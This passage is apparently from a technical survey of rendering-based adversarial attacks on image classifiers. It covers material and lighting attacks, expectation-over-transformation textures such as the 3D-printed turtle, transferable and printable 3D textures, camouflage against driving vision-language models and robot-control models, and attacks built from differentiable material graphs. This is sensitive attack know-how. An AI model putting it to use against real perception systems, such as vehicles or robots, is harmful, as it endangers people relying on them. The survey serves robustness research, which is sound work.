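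### Why a single material setting gains so little

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the coupling between pixels, and a linear approximation shows how much this can cost. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$, and suppose that no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A pixel attack moves every value in the direction that helps, so the loss rises by

$$\Delta L_{\text{pixel}}=\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

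A material attack can choose only the amount $\delta$ by which it changes the parameter. If $s_i$ is the sensitivity of value $i$ to the parameter, the best it can do is

$$\Delta L_{\text{material}}=\delta\left|\sum_i g_i s_i\right|$$

where $\delta$ must be small enough that $\delta|s_i|\le\epsilon$ everywhere. The absolute value now stands outside the sum, so gradients of opposite sign cancel.

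Suppose four pixel values have gradients 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.45, and $\epsilon=0.05$. The pixel attack brightens the first and third and darkens the other two, and gains $0.05\times1.65=0.0825$. Now suppose one parameter, such as the lightness of the glaze, changes all four values equally, with $s_i=1$. The gradients add up to −0.05, so the attacker darkens the glaze and gains $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$, which is 33 times less.

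The loss depends on how well the parameter's pattern matches the gradients. If the second and fourth values responded only half as strongly, the sum would be 0.375 and the gain about 0.019. If they responded in the opposite direction, the material attack would gain the full 0.0825. Changing the roughness raises some pixel values and lowers others, but the lamp and the shape of the mug determine which ones, and there is no reason to expect the classifier's gradients to follow the same pattern. Adding more parameters gives the attacker more patterns to combine.

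The gradients usually cancel more in a whole image than with four values. If $n$ gradients have similar sizes and random signs, the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to $n$, while the size of their plain sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. For 150,528 values, the pixel attack would have a nearly 400-fold advantage over a parameter that affected all of them equally.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for attackers with several parameters. If an attacker of a linear classifier can change the input only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as it would be without that restriction. With the renderer's numbers, this factor is about 1.2 for the normals, 4 for the 8,192 directions of the light map and 37 for the 108 material parameters. The success of the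 three attacks followed the same order.

The agreement is suggestive, but the theorem assumes random directions, and a renderer produces smooth, highly structured ones. Counting parameters also exaggerates the attacker's freedom, because most changes to the light map hardly affect how a matt surface looks. The theorem also concerns the total size of a change, while Zeng and colleagues capped the largest change to any one value.

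### Whether the search was good enough

The linear argument covers small changes, for which gradients are a reliable guide, but they can be unreliable for larger changes to a few parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers by changing only three numbers, a rotation angle of up to 30 degrees and a shift in each of two directions. A grid search, which tries evenly spaced combinations, was much stronger than gradient steps and reduced a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 31%. Plots of the loss showed many separate peaks, and gradient steps can get stuck on a low one. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed the result with a grid of 775 combinations.

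The same could be true of gloss. If a mug has a single roughness value, an attacker could find a misclassification without gradients by rendering it at a hundred settings and checking the classifier's answer for each. Trying ten values each for roughness, metalness and three colour channels would take 100,000 renderings, which is feasible with a fast renderer. A grid search over 108 parameters is infeasible, though other gradient-free searches remain possible.

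The material attack may also have been weakened by its step size. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues note that the 108 parameters have different scales, and they rescaled each one before training a network to predict them. With a single step size, FGSM changes every parameter by the same amount, which may be tiny for one and drastic for another. Zeng and colleagues describe using one step size, chosen by trial, for all the material parameters. If Zeng and colleagues did no rescaling, the figures of 18.9% and 3.4% are probably lower than a better search would find under the same cap. They reported that the attack still failed on some objects with more steps, so running it for longer would not have closed the gap.

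In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on half a million renderings with randomly varied cameras and lights. They then looked for errors close to correctly classified pictures using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly samples settings near the best ones found so far. Changing only the lights, they found an error for 42% of pictures with a ResNet-18 and for between 25% and 65% across seven networks. All the objects kept one fixed material.

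These rates are higher than the 14% that Zeng and colleagues obtained on ResNet-34 by changing the light, but the studies differ in more than their search method. Madan and colleagues put no cap on the change in the image, and their networks classified only 58% to 82% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The least accurate networks were vision transformers, a newer design than AlexNet and ResNet, and they were also the easiest to fool. The experiment therefore can't separate a weakness of transformers from the effect of low accuracy.

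### Rebuilding a pixel attack from a physical scene

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a change to the physical scene could produce the same picture as a pixel attack. They took successful pixel attacks and searched for changes to the normals, light and material that would make the rendered picture as close as possible to the attacked one, measured by the total absolute difference between pixels. In the earlier version of the paper, none of the 255 rendered copies fooled the network. In the final version, the wrong label remained in 8 cases, and the slides from their 2019 talk give the failure rate as 97%. Re-rendering mostly restored the correct label, so they proposed it as a defence.

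Their conclusion that most pixel attacks are "inauthentic", meaning that they correspond to no real scene, is stronger than the test supports. A successful pixel attack changed each value by only about one level out of 255, so a copy that is wrong by one level on average may have lost the whole attack while still looking nearly perfect. The search also compared pixels without checking whether the copy fooled the classifier. If it began from the original scene, as seems likely, a search that made no progress would still end with the correct label. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that stronger optimisation methods might succeed where theirs failed.

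The result also depends on the choice of parameters. The renderer gave each object one material and had no albedo map, so it could not recolour an object point by point, which can copy almost any pixel attack from one viewpoint. The slides call such recolouring "unrealistic to implement", but people do print and paint detailed patterns on objects. The reverse test is good evidence that changing the reflectance of a whole object cannot easily imitate a pixel attack, but it doesn't show that no physical scene could produce the attacked pictures.

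### What counts as a small change of material

The cap of 18 levels was fair to the pixel attack but perhaps not to the material attack. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an Lp limit on pixels is a one-sided test of whether two pictures look alike, because pictures that differ little in every pixel look alike, but so can pictures that differ a lot. For example, shifting a striped shirt by the width of one stripe can turn white pixels black without changing what the shirt is.

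Liu and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the physical parameters instead, which they call parametric norm-balls. In their comparison pictures, a pixel attack whose largest change is about 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, ruins the image, while a change of lighting or shape with the same largest pixel difference still looks like a photograph of an ordinary object. A difference of 0.82 is more than eleven times the 18-level cap in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. Somebody who swaps a matt mug for a glossy one has no reason to stay within that cap, because the mug is still easy to recognise.

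A pixel cap can be an arbitrary limit on gloss, because the change it allows to the same glaze depends on how bright the lamp is. For a black mug with the glaze used earlier ($a=0.3$), lit from right beside the camera, the highlight formula implies that an attacker can raise $a$ to about 0.50 under a cap of 18 levels. At that value, the centre of the highlight has darkened by the full 18 levels, while a ring further out, at $n\cdot h=0.9$, has brightened by only about one. The brightest few pixels therefore determine the limit for the whole mug. If the lamp is three times as bright and the camera's exposure stays the same, the attacker can raise $a$ only to about 0.34.

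A parameter-space limit avoids this, but limits on different parameters are in different units and can't be compared directly. In their tests, Liu and colleagues allowed each lighting coefficient to change by 0.1 and each point on a surface to move by at most 0.002 along each axis. Both limits may be sensible, but there is no reason to assume they are equally strict. If the attack on lighting succeeds more often than the attack on shape, classifiers may be more sensitive to lighting, or 0.1 may have been the looser limit.

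Even for a single parameter, changes of the same size can have very different effects. In the glTF format, where $a$ is the square of the stored roughness $r$, the brightness at the centre of a highlight is roughly proportional to $1/r^4$. Raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the centre about five times dimmer, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.6 times dimmer. Limiting the change in roughness to 0.1 therefore allows a striking change to a polished object but a barely noticeable one to a dull object.

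Madan and colleagues made changes in different units comparable by dividing each change by the range over which the parameter varied in training. Their lighting attack on the ResNet-18 needed an average change of 6.5% of the range, and their camera attack 1.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They let the camera's distance vary from 0.5 to 8 units, for instance, and the same movement would be a smaller percentage of a wider range. For materials, the range could come from a large collection of measured surfaces, so that the limit reflected how much real objects differ.

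No numerical limit guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. If an attack on the question-answering network makes a rubber ball look like polished steel, "metal" is no longer a wrong answer. An object's class is usually less likely to change than its material, since a mug can be clay or copper, but a large enough change could still confuse a person. The direct remedy is to ask people. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, paid 679 workers to check that each of their computer-generated test pictures still showed the object in its label. Zeng and colleagues relied on the pixel cap instead.

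### Newer classifiers

AlexNet and ResNet-34 are now old networks, and no published study appears to have repeated the material test on current classifiers, with one adjustable reflectance for the whole object and a pixel attack for comparison. *RenderBender* lists vision transformers among the newer designs that future attacks should cover.

More recent attacks have the necessary parameters but use them differently. *R-PGA* (2026), an attack on object detectors, reconstructs an object with albedo, roughness and metalness at each point. It then optimises the albedo to create its camouflage and uses the rest of the model to keep that pattern separate from the effects of light.

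*ImageNet-D* provides the nearest evidence on newer models, though it does not use gradients through a reflectance model. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of objects "made of" each of 32 materials, such as a backpack made of leather. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, named the object correctly in 93.75% of them. Unusual materials therefore caused few errors when they were chosen without regard to the classifier.

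Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that people could still recognise but that four models, including that version of CLIP, all got wrong, which left 573 in the material group. Models that played no part in the selection also did badly on these pictures. ResNet-101 was right on 13.4%, a large vision transformer on 15.5% and a smaller version of CLIP on 29.3%. Failures that several models share therefore carry over to other models. But the material may not have caused the errors, because each generated picture also had its own shape, viewpoint and background. Repeating the older experiment with everything except the BRDF held fixed could settle this.

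## Changing the colour pattern on a 3D object

Changing the reflectance of a whole mug helps an attacker little, because all its pixels change together. Painting a pattern on the mug lets the attacker change different parts separately. A pattern stored as a 512 by 512 albedo map has 786,432 colour values, and the attacker can choose each one separately, which is more freedom than a pixel attack has on a 224 by 224 image. But the same pattern has to work from every view and under every lamp.

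### Optimising one pattern for many views

A pattern computed for a single view often stops working when the view changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with this. EOT optimises the pattern for its average effect over many sampled views, lights and distortions. With $x$ for the original texture map and $x'$ for the altered one, the attacker looks for

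$$\arg\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\big\|\text{LAB}(t(x'))-\text{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Each $t$ is one way of rendering the map as a picture, with a particular camera position, lamp and background, and the attacker draws each $t$ from the range $T$. $P(y^*\mid t(x'))$ is the classifier's score for the wrong class that the attacker wants. The other term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty compares rendered pictures, not texture maps, so a change on the underside of an object adds nothing to the penalty if it isn't visible from any sampled camera position.

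The renderer can be very simple. For a fixed view and light, each pixel is a weighted sum of a few texture points plus a constant, so the whole picture is $Mx+b$. The matrix $M$ records which texture points each pixel reads and how strongly they count, and $b$ holds the background and anything else that does not depend on albedo, such as the white highlight on a glaze. This is exact only if no light bounces from one painted spot to another, because such light depends on the product of two albedos. The gradient for the texture is then $M^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial I$, and each round of the optimisation runs as follows:

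1. Draw a batch of views, lights and backgrounds. Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time but kept up to 32 from the previous round, because computing $M$ for a new view is slow.
2. Render the object in each of them with the current texture.
3. Run the classifier on every picture and average the objective over the batch.
4. Send the gradient of that average back through each $M$ to the texture map.
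5. Change the texture by a small step and clip any colour that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose one spot on the mug appears in three sampled views, and brightening it would change the objective at rates of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5. The average is about +0.13, so the attacker brightens the spot a little, even though this lowers the objective in the third view. The same kind of cancellation weakened the single material setting, but there it happened between pixels instead of views. EOT therefore favours spots where the same change helps in most views. It maximises an average, so the finished pattern may still fail from some directions, and it is not guaranteed to work outside the range $T$.

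The views need to vary in 3D, because rotating a flat picture of a mug never shows its far side. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tests a defence for classifiers against a version of EOT that shifts, rotates and flips the finished picture, and against an attack that renders the object again from each viewpoint. It describes the second attack as more robust to changes of view.

### The turtle and the baseball

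Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. They took ten 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and made 20 textures for each, every one designed to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class. They rendered each object from 100 new random views. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 83.4% of views and a correct answer in 1.1%, compared with 68.8% correct for the original textures. The attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, with a long tail of textures that did much worse than average.

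The same method did better on flat images. For 1,000 photographs subjected to modest rotation, scaling and noise, its success rate was 96.4%, and the visible change per pixel was about a hundredth as large. The pictures differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but the result fits the researchers' observation that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change.

The physical test used two 3D-printed objects, a turtle patterned so that the classifier would label it "rifle" and a baseball patterned so that it would be labelled "espresso". Each was photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many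 of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball, so the pattern seems to carry features that several related classes share. The test shows that the attack can work on physical objects, but two objects are too few to estimate how often it would.

### What happens with a single view

Xiao and colleagues tested a colour attack that did not have to work from many views. They used uniformly coloured 3D objects from seven classes, with 72 combinations of camera and light for each class, and kept only the combinations in which the classifier identified the object correctly. They then recoloured the triangles of each object to make the classifier choose each of the other six classes in turn. The success rates against DenseNet and Inception-v3 were 98.6% and 100% respectively, even for the hardest target class for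 each object. The average colour change was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each of these textures had to work from only one camera position under one light, so their success rates can't be compared with the turtle's. The same researchers varied the view in their attack on shape. Altered shapes optimised for 15 views succeeded in 79% of unseen views within a 15-degree range and in 48% within a 60-degree range. A colour pattern would also have to work across views, though its success may fall at a different rate as the range widens.

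### Patterns that fool other classifiers

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights needs a pattern that transfers from other models. In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization* (2022), Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues optimised each texture against six classifiers at once. Two were ordinary and four were "robust", meaning they had been trained on adversarial examples. Perturbations computed on robust models tend to contain recognisable features of the target class, such as an ostrich's plumage, instead of fine noise. Pestana and colleagues report that adding the robust models made the textures more realistic and more transferable.

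They gave a 3D model of a tank six textures, each aimed at a different class, including "banana", "gorilla" and "ostrich". They rendered it from 8 views against 21 backgrounds and tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on the images. The average accuracy fell from 73.4% to about 3%. Three of the 18 classifiers have the same design as a model used to make the textures, but leaving them out hardly changes the average. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so this result is easier to achieve than the intended wrong answers that Athalye and colleagues counted.

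As a control, Pestana and colleagues wrapped a photograph of a banana round the tank. Most models still classified it as a tank, and "banana" was among the top five predictions only once. The optimisation therefore does more than paste a picture of the target onto the object.

The paper also reports that including backgrounds in the optimisation lowers accuracy from 13.0% to 1.9%. But the 13.0% average seems to include the unpainted tank. The six textures alone average about 3.1%, so the benefit is much smaller than it looks.

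Transfer also depends on how the attacker represents the colours. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong et al., 2023) reconstructs an object from photographs as a neural radiance field, a model that computes colour and density at any point in space. Its version, TT3D, looks up features for the point in a 3D grid, and a small neural network turns them into a colour. The attacker changes the grid and the network's weights rather than setting the colour of each point directly. Changing a feature in the grid recolours the points near it, while changing a weight can recolour points all over the object. TT3D also moves the surface points slightly.

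Huang and colleagues attacked 100 objects using ResNet-101 and rendered each from 100 random viewpoints. The table shows how often ResNet-101 and ten other classifiers gave the intended wrong answer.

| What the attacker optimised | ResNet-101 | Ten other models, average | Ten other models, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of each point, plus shape | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.8–8.7% |
| Colour network only | 56.9% | 33.0% | 22.9–56.2% |
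| Feature grid only | 80.9% | 52.9% | 37.3–80.6% |
| Grid and network, shape fixed | 91.6% | 61.1% | 49.5–78.5% |
| Grid and network, plus shape | 89.0% | 65.4% | 51.5–89.1% |

Choosing every colour freely produced an attack that worked almost perfectly on one model but was almost useless on the rest. The freely chosen colours looked like noise, even though the researchers had placed no limit on them, while TT3D's textures had recognisable content. Moving the surface added only about four points to the average, so most of the effect came from the colours. The results also depend on the source model, and textures made with DenseNet-121 reached between 36% and 71% on the other models.

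Success rates were lower in other renderers. The rate on ResNet-101 fell to 60.7% in MeshLab and 83.9% in Blender, and the average on the other ten models fell to about 49% and 48% respectively. Huang and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, which understates a drop of 28 points in MeshLab. They also printed 20 objects and filmed them from all sides against three backgrounds. Between 76% and 92% of frames produced the intended answer, but these tests used the same models that were used to make the textures, so they are not evidence of transfer.

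### Keeping the pattern smooth and printable

A texture optimised without restrictions may contain specks too fine for a printer to reproduce or for a distant camera to see. A smoothness penalty discourages them. Pestana and colleagues add the total variation of the rendered image $I$ to the loss:

$$V(I)=\sum_{a,b}|I_{a+1,b}-I_{a,b}|+|I_{a,b+1}-I_{a,b}|$$

Here $a$ and $b$ number the rows and columns of pixels, so the penalty adds up the differences between neighbours. Xiao and colleagues square the differences instead:

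$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_i\sum_{q\in N(i)}\|I_i-I_q\|_2^2$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of four pixels next to pixel $i$. The choice affects what the pattern looks like. Suppose the brightness along a row rises by 0.6. Total variation charges 0.6 whether the rise is one sharp edge or six steps of 0.1. The squared penalty, counting each pair once, charges 0.36 for the edge and only 0.06 for the steps. Total variation therefore removes specks but tolerates crisp shapes, while the squared penalty favours gradual shading.

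Fine detail doesn't seem to be essential to the attack. Pestana and colleagues normally gave the penalty a weight of $10^{-6}$. When they raised it to 0.01 on a submarine aimed at "killer whale" and "grey whale", the textures became visibly blurred but still fooled most of the models in their examples.

Printability is a separate problem, because a perfectly smooth pattern can still use a colour that no ink produces. Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames in 2016, introduced a non-printability score for this:

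$$\text{NPS}=\sum_i\;\prod_{c\in C}|x'_i-c|$$

$C$ is a set of colours that the printer can reproduce, and $x'_i$ is the colour of point $i$ on the pattern. The penalty for each point is the product of the distances between $x'_i$ and every colour in $C$, so it is zero if $x'_i$ matches any of them. With three printable greys at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.6 has a penalty of $0.5\times0.1\times0.3=0.015$. With a large palette, the product of many small factors is close to zero even for colours outside $C$, so a common variant uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which is 0.1 in this example.

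The score relies on the printer reproducing colours consistently. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they treated the error as another random transformation in EOT. In each sample, they multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 either way, so a value of 0.5 could end up anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. This approach needs no measured palette, but the pattern has to be stronger to survive such large errors. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have allowed a less visible pattern.

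### Textures against vision-language models

Textures made with an ordinary classifier can also mislead image-captioning models. Huang and colleagues gave one such model, BLIP, images of their objects on a white background, and 32% of the captions named the attacker's chosen class.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly attacks Dolphins, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, by painting a simulated car. The attack optimises the car's texture to make the model's internal features for the painted car as different as possible from those for the ordinary car. Lowering the score of one label would be a poor objective because the model can word its answers in many ways. The texture succeeded in 78% of tests on planning, 56% on prediction and 28% on perception, an average of 54%. The best earlier car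 camouflage, designed for object detectors, averaged 24%.

The attack was less successful at low camera angles, so Kong and colleagues sampled those views three times as often during optimisation. This raised the average success rate from 45% to 50%, which shows that an attacker can choose the EOT distribution to strengthen weak views and doesn't have to match how often each view occurs in real life. All the tests were in a simulator, and the attack worked mainly when the attacker had access to the model's weights.

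The paper also reports a success rate of only 7% for a pixel attack on the same model, although its three entries average 4.7%. This difference doesn't show that textures are stronger in general, because the pixel attack's changes were limited while the texture could repaint the whole car.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) reports still higher rates against models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Its textures made simulated robots fail between 69% and 91% of tasks on average, depending on the model and the attacker's aim, compared with 3% to 24% without an attack. These failures are of control rather than classification, but the study also compares a texture with a flat adversarial patch, which the classifier papers do not. The patch caused failure every time in its original position, but only 67% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object turned.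 With the textures, the failure rate stayed between 81% and 88%.

Chen and colleagues set one colour at each corner of the object's triangles and blended between them, because they expected a full texture map to overfit. Huang and colleagues found that colouring individual points caused overfitting. The two views are compatible if overfitting depends on how many colours the attacker can choose independently. A coarse object has far fewer triangle corners than a texture map has points, while a finely reconstructed object has thousands of corners.

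### Are textures pixels by another name?

Liu and colleagues regard texture attacks as pixel attacks because they treat the points of a texture map as independent. Xiao and colleagues reply that the pixels of a rendered image are not independent, because shape, texture and light together determine them.

For a single view, changing an object's colour pattern is largely equivalent to changing the pixels it covers in the image. If a mug fills 20,000 pixels, the attacker can use the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 texture map to control 60,000 colour values in the image. The near-perfect results of Xiao and colleagues at fixed viewpoints are therefore to be expected, as they would be for a pixel attack.

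Fourteen views of the mug contain 840,000 colour values, more than the map can set independently. Conflicts start well before the total gets that high, because neighbouring views show the same paint and the attacker can't brighten a spot in one view while darkening it in another. This is why the patch and texture tests by Chen and colleagues gave such different results once the object moved.

Lighting also limits a painted pattern, because paint can only change the share of light that a surface reflects, and that share can't exceed 1. Suppose a shaded spot has an albedo of 0.7 and would have a brightness of 0.05 if it were perfectly white. Repainting can raise its brightness by at most $0.3\times0.05=0.015$, half of what a pixel attack with a limit of 0.03 could add. A painted pattern can therefore do little on the shaded side of an object, while a pixel attack can change that side as easily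 as any other. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the failure rate fell from 88% to 77% when the lighting in the renderer used for optimisation didn't match the lighting in the simulator.

Part of the objection still holds, because some texture attacks vary the colour of each point independently. When Huang and colleagues did this, they got noise that worked on only one classifier, which is the behaviour Liu and colleagues dislike in pixel attacks. Linking the colours through a grid and a network largely removed this problem. Texture attacks therefore do not have to vary points independently, and doing so is a poor choice for an attacker who needs the attack to transfer to other classifiers.

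A surface has one pattern for all views only if its colour doesn't depend on the viewing direction. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked object detectors using a digital scene format that stores a different colour for each direction. They could hide several textures in one car, each visible only from certain viewpoints. Matt paint can't do this, but a lenticular print, a ridged plastic sheet whose picture changes with the viewing angle, does something similar.

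## Attacks made from artists' material graphs

Huang and colleagues made their textures transfer better by linking the colours through a neural network. Graphics artists have long linked a surface's colours with material graphs. A material graph is a network of image operations that generates a material's texture maps. An artist controls it through hundreds or thousands of settings instead of hundreds of thousands of separate colours. Researchers made these graphs differentiable so that software could copy a material from a photograph, and an attacker can use the same gradients to raise a classifier's loss.

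### What a material graph contains

Generator nodes create patterns, such as random noise, scratches or rows of bricks. Filter nodes alter the patterns they receive, for example by blurring or warping them, raising their contrast or blending two together. The connections run one way, from the generators to the finished maps, which usually give albedo, surface normals, roughness and metalness.

In a graph for a brick wall, a generator might draw pale rectangles with dark gaps between them. A warp filter makes the edges crooked, and a colour filter produces the albedo map by turning the rectangles red and the gaps grey. Other filters produce the surface normals by blurring the warped rectangles and treating brightness as height, or make the gaps rougher than the bricks. Increasing the warp therefore changes the wall's colour, relief and gloss together.

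Real graphs are much larger. *MATch* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows one for leather with 43 filter nodes and 127 settings, and describes typical production graphs as even more complex.

### Differentiable filters

Shi and colleagues wanted to turn a single flash photograph of a surface into an editable material. Their method picks a suitable material graph from a library, renders its output and adjusts the graph's settings until the rendered image resembles the photograph. This requires the derivative of the rendered image with respect to every setting, which the artists' software did not provide.

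Shi and colleagues noticed that nearly all filter nodes either compute each pixel from its neighbours with a convolution, as blurs and edge detectors do, or apply the same function to each pixel separately, as contrast curves and blends do. Convolutional neural networks consist largely of the same two operations, so machine-learning software can already differentiate them. Shi and colleagues wrote DiffMat, a library that translates graphs from Substance Designer, Adobe's widely used material editor, into PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and they translated 88 graphs.

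Two pieces of the same leather never have wrinkles in the same places, so instead of comparing pixels, MATch passes both pictures through VGG, an older image classifier, and compares statistics of the network's internal features. The gradient therefore already runs from a classifier back to the material's settings. An attacker would only have to replace the measure of resemblance with the loss for the correct class.

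### Why generators were harder

A brick generator draws a whole number of bricks in each row, so its output has no derivative with respect to that number, or to the random seed. Shi and colleagues computed the generators' patterns in advance and kept them fixed. They argued that changing a generator's settings mostly produces another piece of the same material, which makes no difference to someone who only wants convincing leather.

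A random seed that rearranges the wrinkles without changing the material could be useful to an attacker, because a person would see the same leather while the classifier received different pixels. An attacker could also search over seeds without gradients, by trying many and keeping the one on which the classifier performs worst.

Fixed generators also limited MATch at its original task, because it could not correct bricks of the wrong size. Hu, Guerrero and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Node Graph Optimization Using Differentiable Proxies* by training a neural network to imitate each generator. The network takes the generator's settings and outputs the pattern, and its derivatives replace those the generator lacks. Each proxy needed 300,000 example patterns and two to three days of training on one graphics card, so the six they trained for Substance generators took about two weeks of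 computing. Optimising everything together brought the renderings closer to their targets than MATch did. The average error fell from 0.548 to 0.408 for structure and from 1.038 to 0.261 for overall texture statistics.

A proxy can, however, produce patterns that its generator cannot, as Hu and colleagues found when they tried StyleGAN2, a standard image-generating network, without modification. They changed its design so that the generator's settings were its only input, and they switched back to the real generator at the end of each optimisation. An attacker would need that last step even more, because a search for whatever raises a classifier's loss may well settle on the proxy's mistakes.

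In *End-to-End Procedural Material Capture with Proxy-Free Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Li, Shi and Matusik (2023) implemented the generators directly instead of using proxies. Almost all of Substance's noises and patterns rely on one node, the FX-Map. It splits the canvas into four squares, splits each of those into four, and so on, and stamps a small pattern in every square at every level. With one stamp per square, four levels give 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 stamps. A stamp's size, position and brightness vary continuously and have derivatives, but the number of stamps does not. The optimisation therefore alternates between gradient steps for the continuous settings and a gradient-free search for the whole-number ones.

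This version, DiffMat v2, reproduces Substance's patterns almost pixel for pixel, apart from the random numbers. It also works at any resolution, whereas a proxy needs retraining for each new one. The developers say on mit-gfx's *DiffMat* code page that users still need Adobe's software in practice, because programming every generator would take an unrealistic amount of work. They also recommend a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for complex materials.

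### A small graph and its gradient

An invented graph with three nodes is enough to show how such tools can attack a photograph. A generator supplies a fixed noise image $N$. A warp filter shifts the noise, so that each pixel $p$ reads it at a distance $w$ along a fixed direction $d(p)$. A blend filter then mixes the warped noise with the photograph $x$ at opacity $b$:

$$x'(p)=(1-b)\,x(p)+b\,N\big(p+w\,d(p)\big)$$

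The attacker can change $w$ and $b$. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to pixel $p$ of the blended picture, the same quantity that FGSM uses. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\sum_p g_p\,\big(N(p+w\,d(p))-x(p)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=b\sum_p g_p\,N'_d(p)$$

where $N'_d(p)$ is the slope of the noise along $d(p)$ at the point that pixel $p$ reads. Opacity matters most where the noise and the photograph differ, while the warp matters only where the noise is changing. With $b=0.2$, two pixels might contribute as follows:

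| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph $x$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Warped noise | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Blended value $x'$ | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Slope of the noise | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Loss gradient $g_p$ | −2 | +1 |
| Contribution to $\partial L/\partial b$ | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| Contribution to $\partial L/\partial w$ | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The totals are +1.10 for opacity and −0.04 for the warp, so the attacker makes the noise more opaque and warps it less. Raising $b$ to 0.21 changes the two pixels to 0.537 and 0.305, and the loss rises by 0.011.

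The attacker has to cap the opacity $b$ at a level where a person can still recognise the object, because at $b=1$ the photograph is no longer visible and a wrong answer would prove nothing. The warp needs no cap because it never hides more of the photograph. The two settings also have different units, but DiffMat stores each continuous setting on a scale from 0 to 1, which avoids the scaling problem that may have weakened the material attack by Zeng and colleagues.

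With only two settings, most pixels' contributions would cancel out, as they did for a single roughness value. A stronger attack would give each region its own opacity or optimise the noise itself.

The formula doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. In a photograph of a mug on a table, the noise covers the mug, the table and the wall behind them at the same strength, without curving around the mug or darkening on its shaded side. The graph comes from material design, but the attack uses it only to edit an image file and neither changes nor models any material. The nearest physical equivalent would be a patterned film in front of the camera.

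### RenderAttack

*RenderAttack* (Hazra, Bie et al., 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, presents 160 new attacks made from existing material graphs. Researchers had previously created few attacks outside Lp limits because somebody had to design and program each one by hand. Artists had already done much of this design work in large collections of texture graphs. Hazra and colleagues convert such graphs into differentiable transformations and optimise them with gradients. They also introduce a benchmark called ImageNet-RA.

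They report that the benchmark challenges existing robust models and exposes "new regions of attack-space". They also compared leading models and defences to identify promising directions for later work. These findings are qualitative, but the count alone shows that converting graphs is a practical way to make attacks in large numbers.

The attacks may be less varied than one would expect from their number, because graphs from one collection can share many parts. Hazra and colleagues describe the attacks as structurally diverse, but if most of the graphs came from Substance's libraries, for example, many of their patterns would depend on the FX-Map. A classifier that resisted one noise pattern made with the FX-Map might then resist dozens of attacks.

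RenderAttack passes gradients through a texture graph to change a picture, while most of the work in *RenderBender* passes them through a renderer to change a 3D scene.

### ImageNet-UA and models trained against Lp attacks

Four of RenderAttack's seven authors had worked on an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which does provide detailed figures. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced it to measure how classifiers cope with attacks that the classifiers' designers did not anticipate. The first version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, introduced four new attacks. The later version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and the results below come from that version.

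Each attack is a differentiable function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and a set of adjustable numbers $\delta$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

PGD then runs on $\delta$ instead of the pixels. The limit on $\delta$ resembles a parameter-space limit, except that most of the numbers in $\delta$ don't describe physical quantities. Several attacks are in effect small, handmade texture graphs. The Wood attack overlays the image with concentric rings, like those of a tree trunk, and optimises the inputs to the sine waves that draw them. The Gabor attack covers the image with striped noise of a type common in computer graphics. Others imitate snow, pixelation or a corrupted file.

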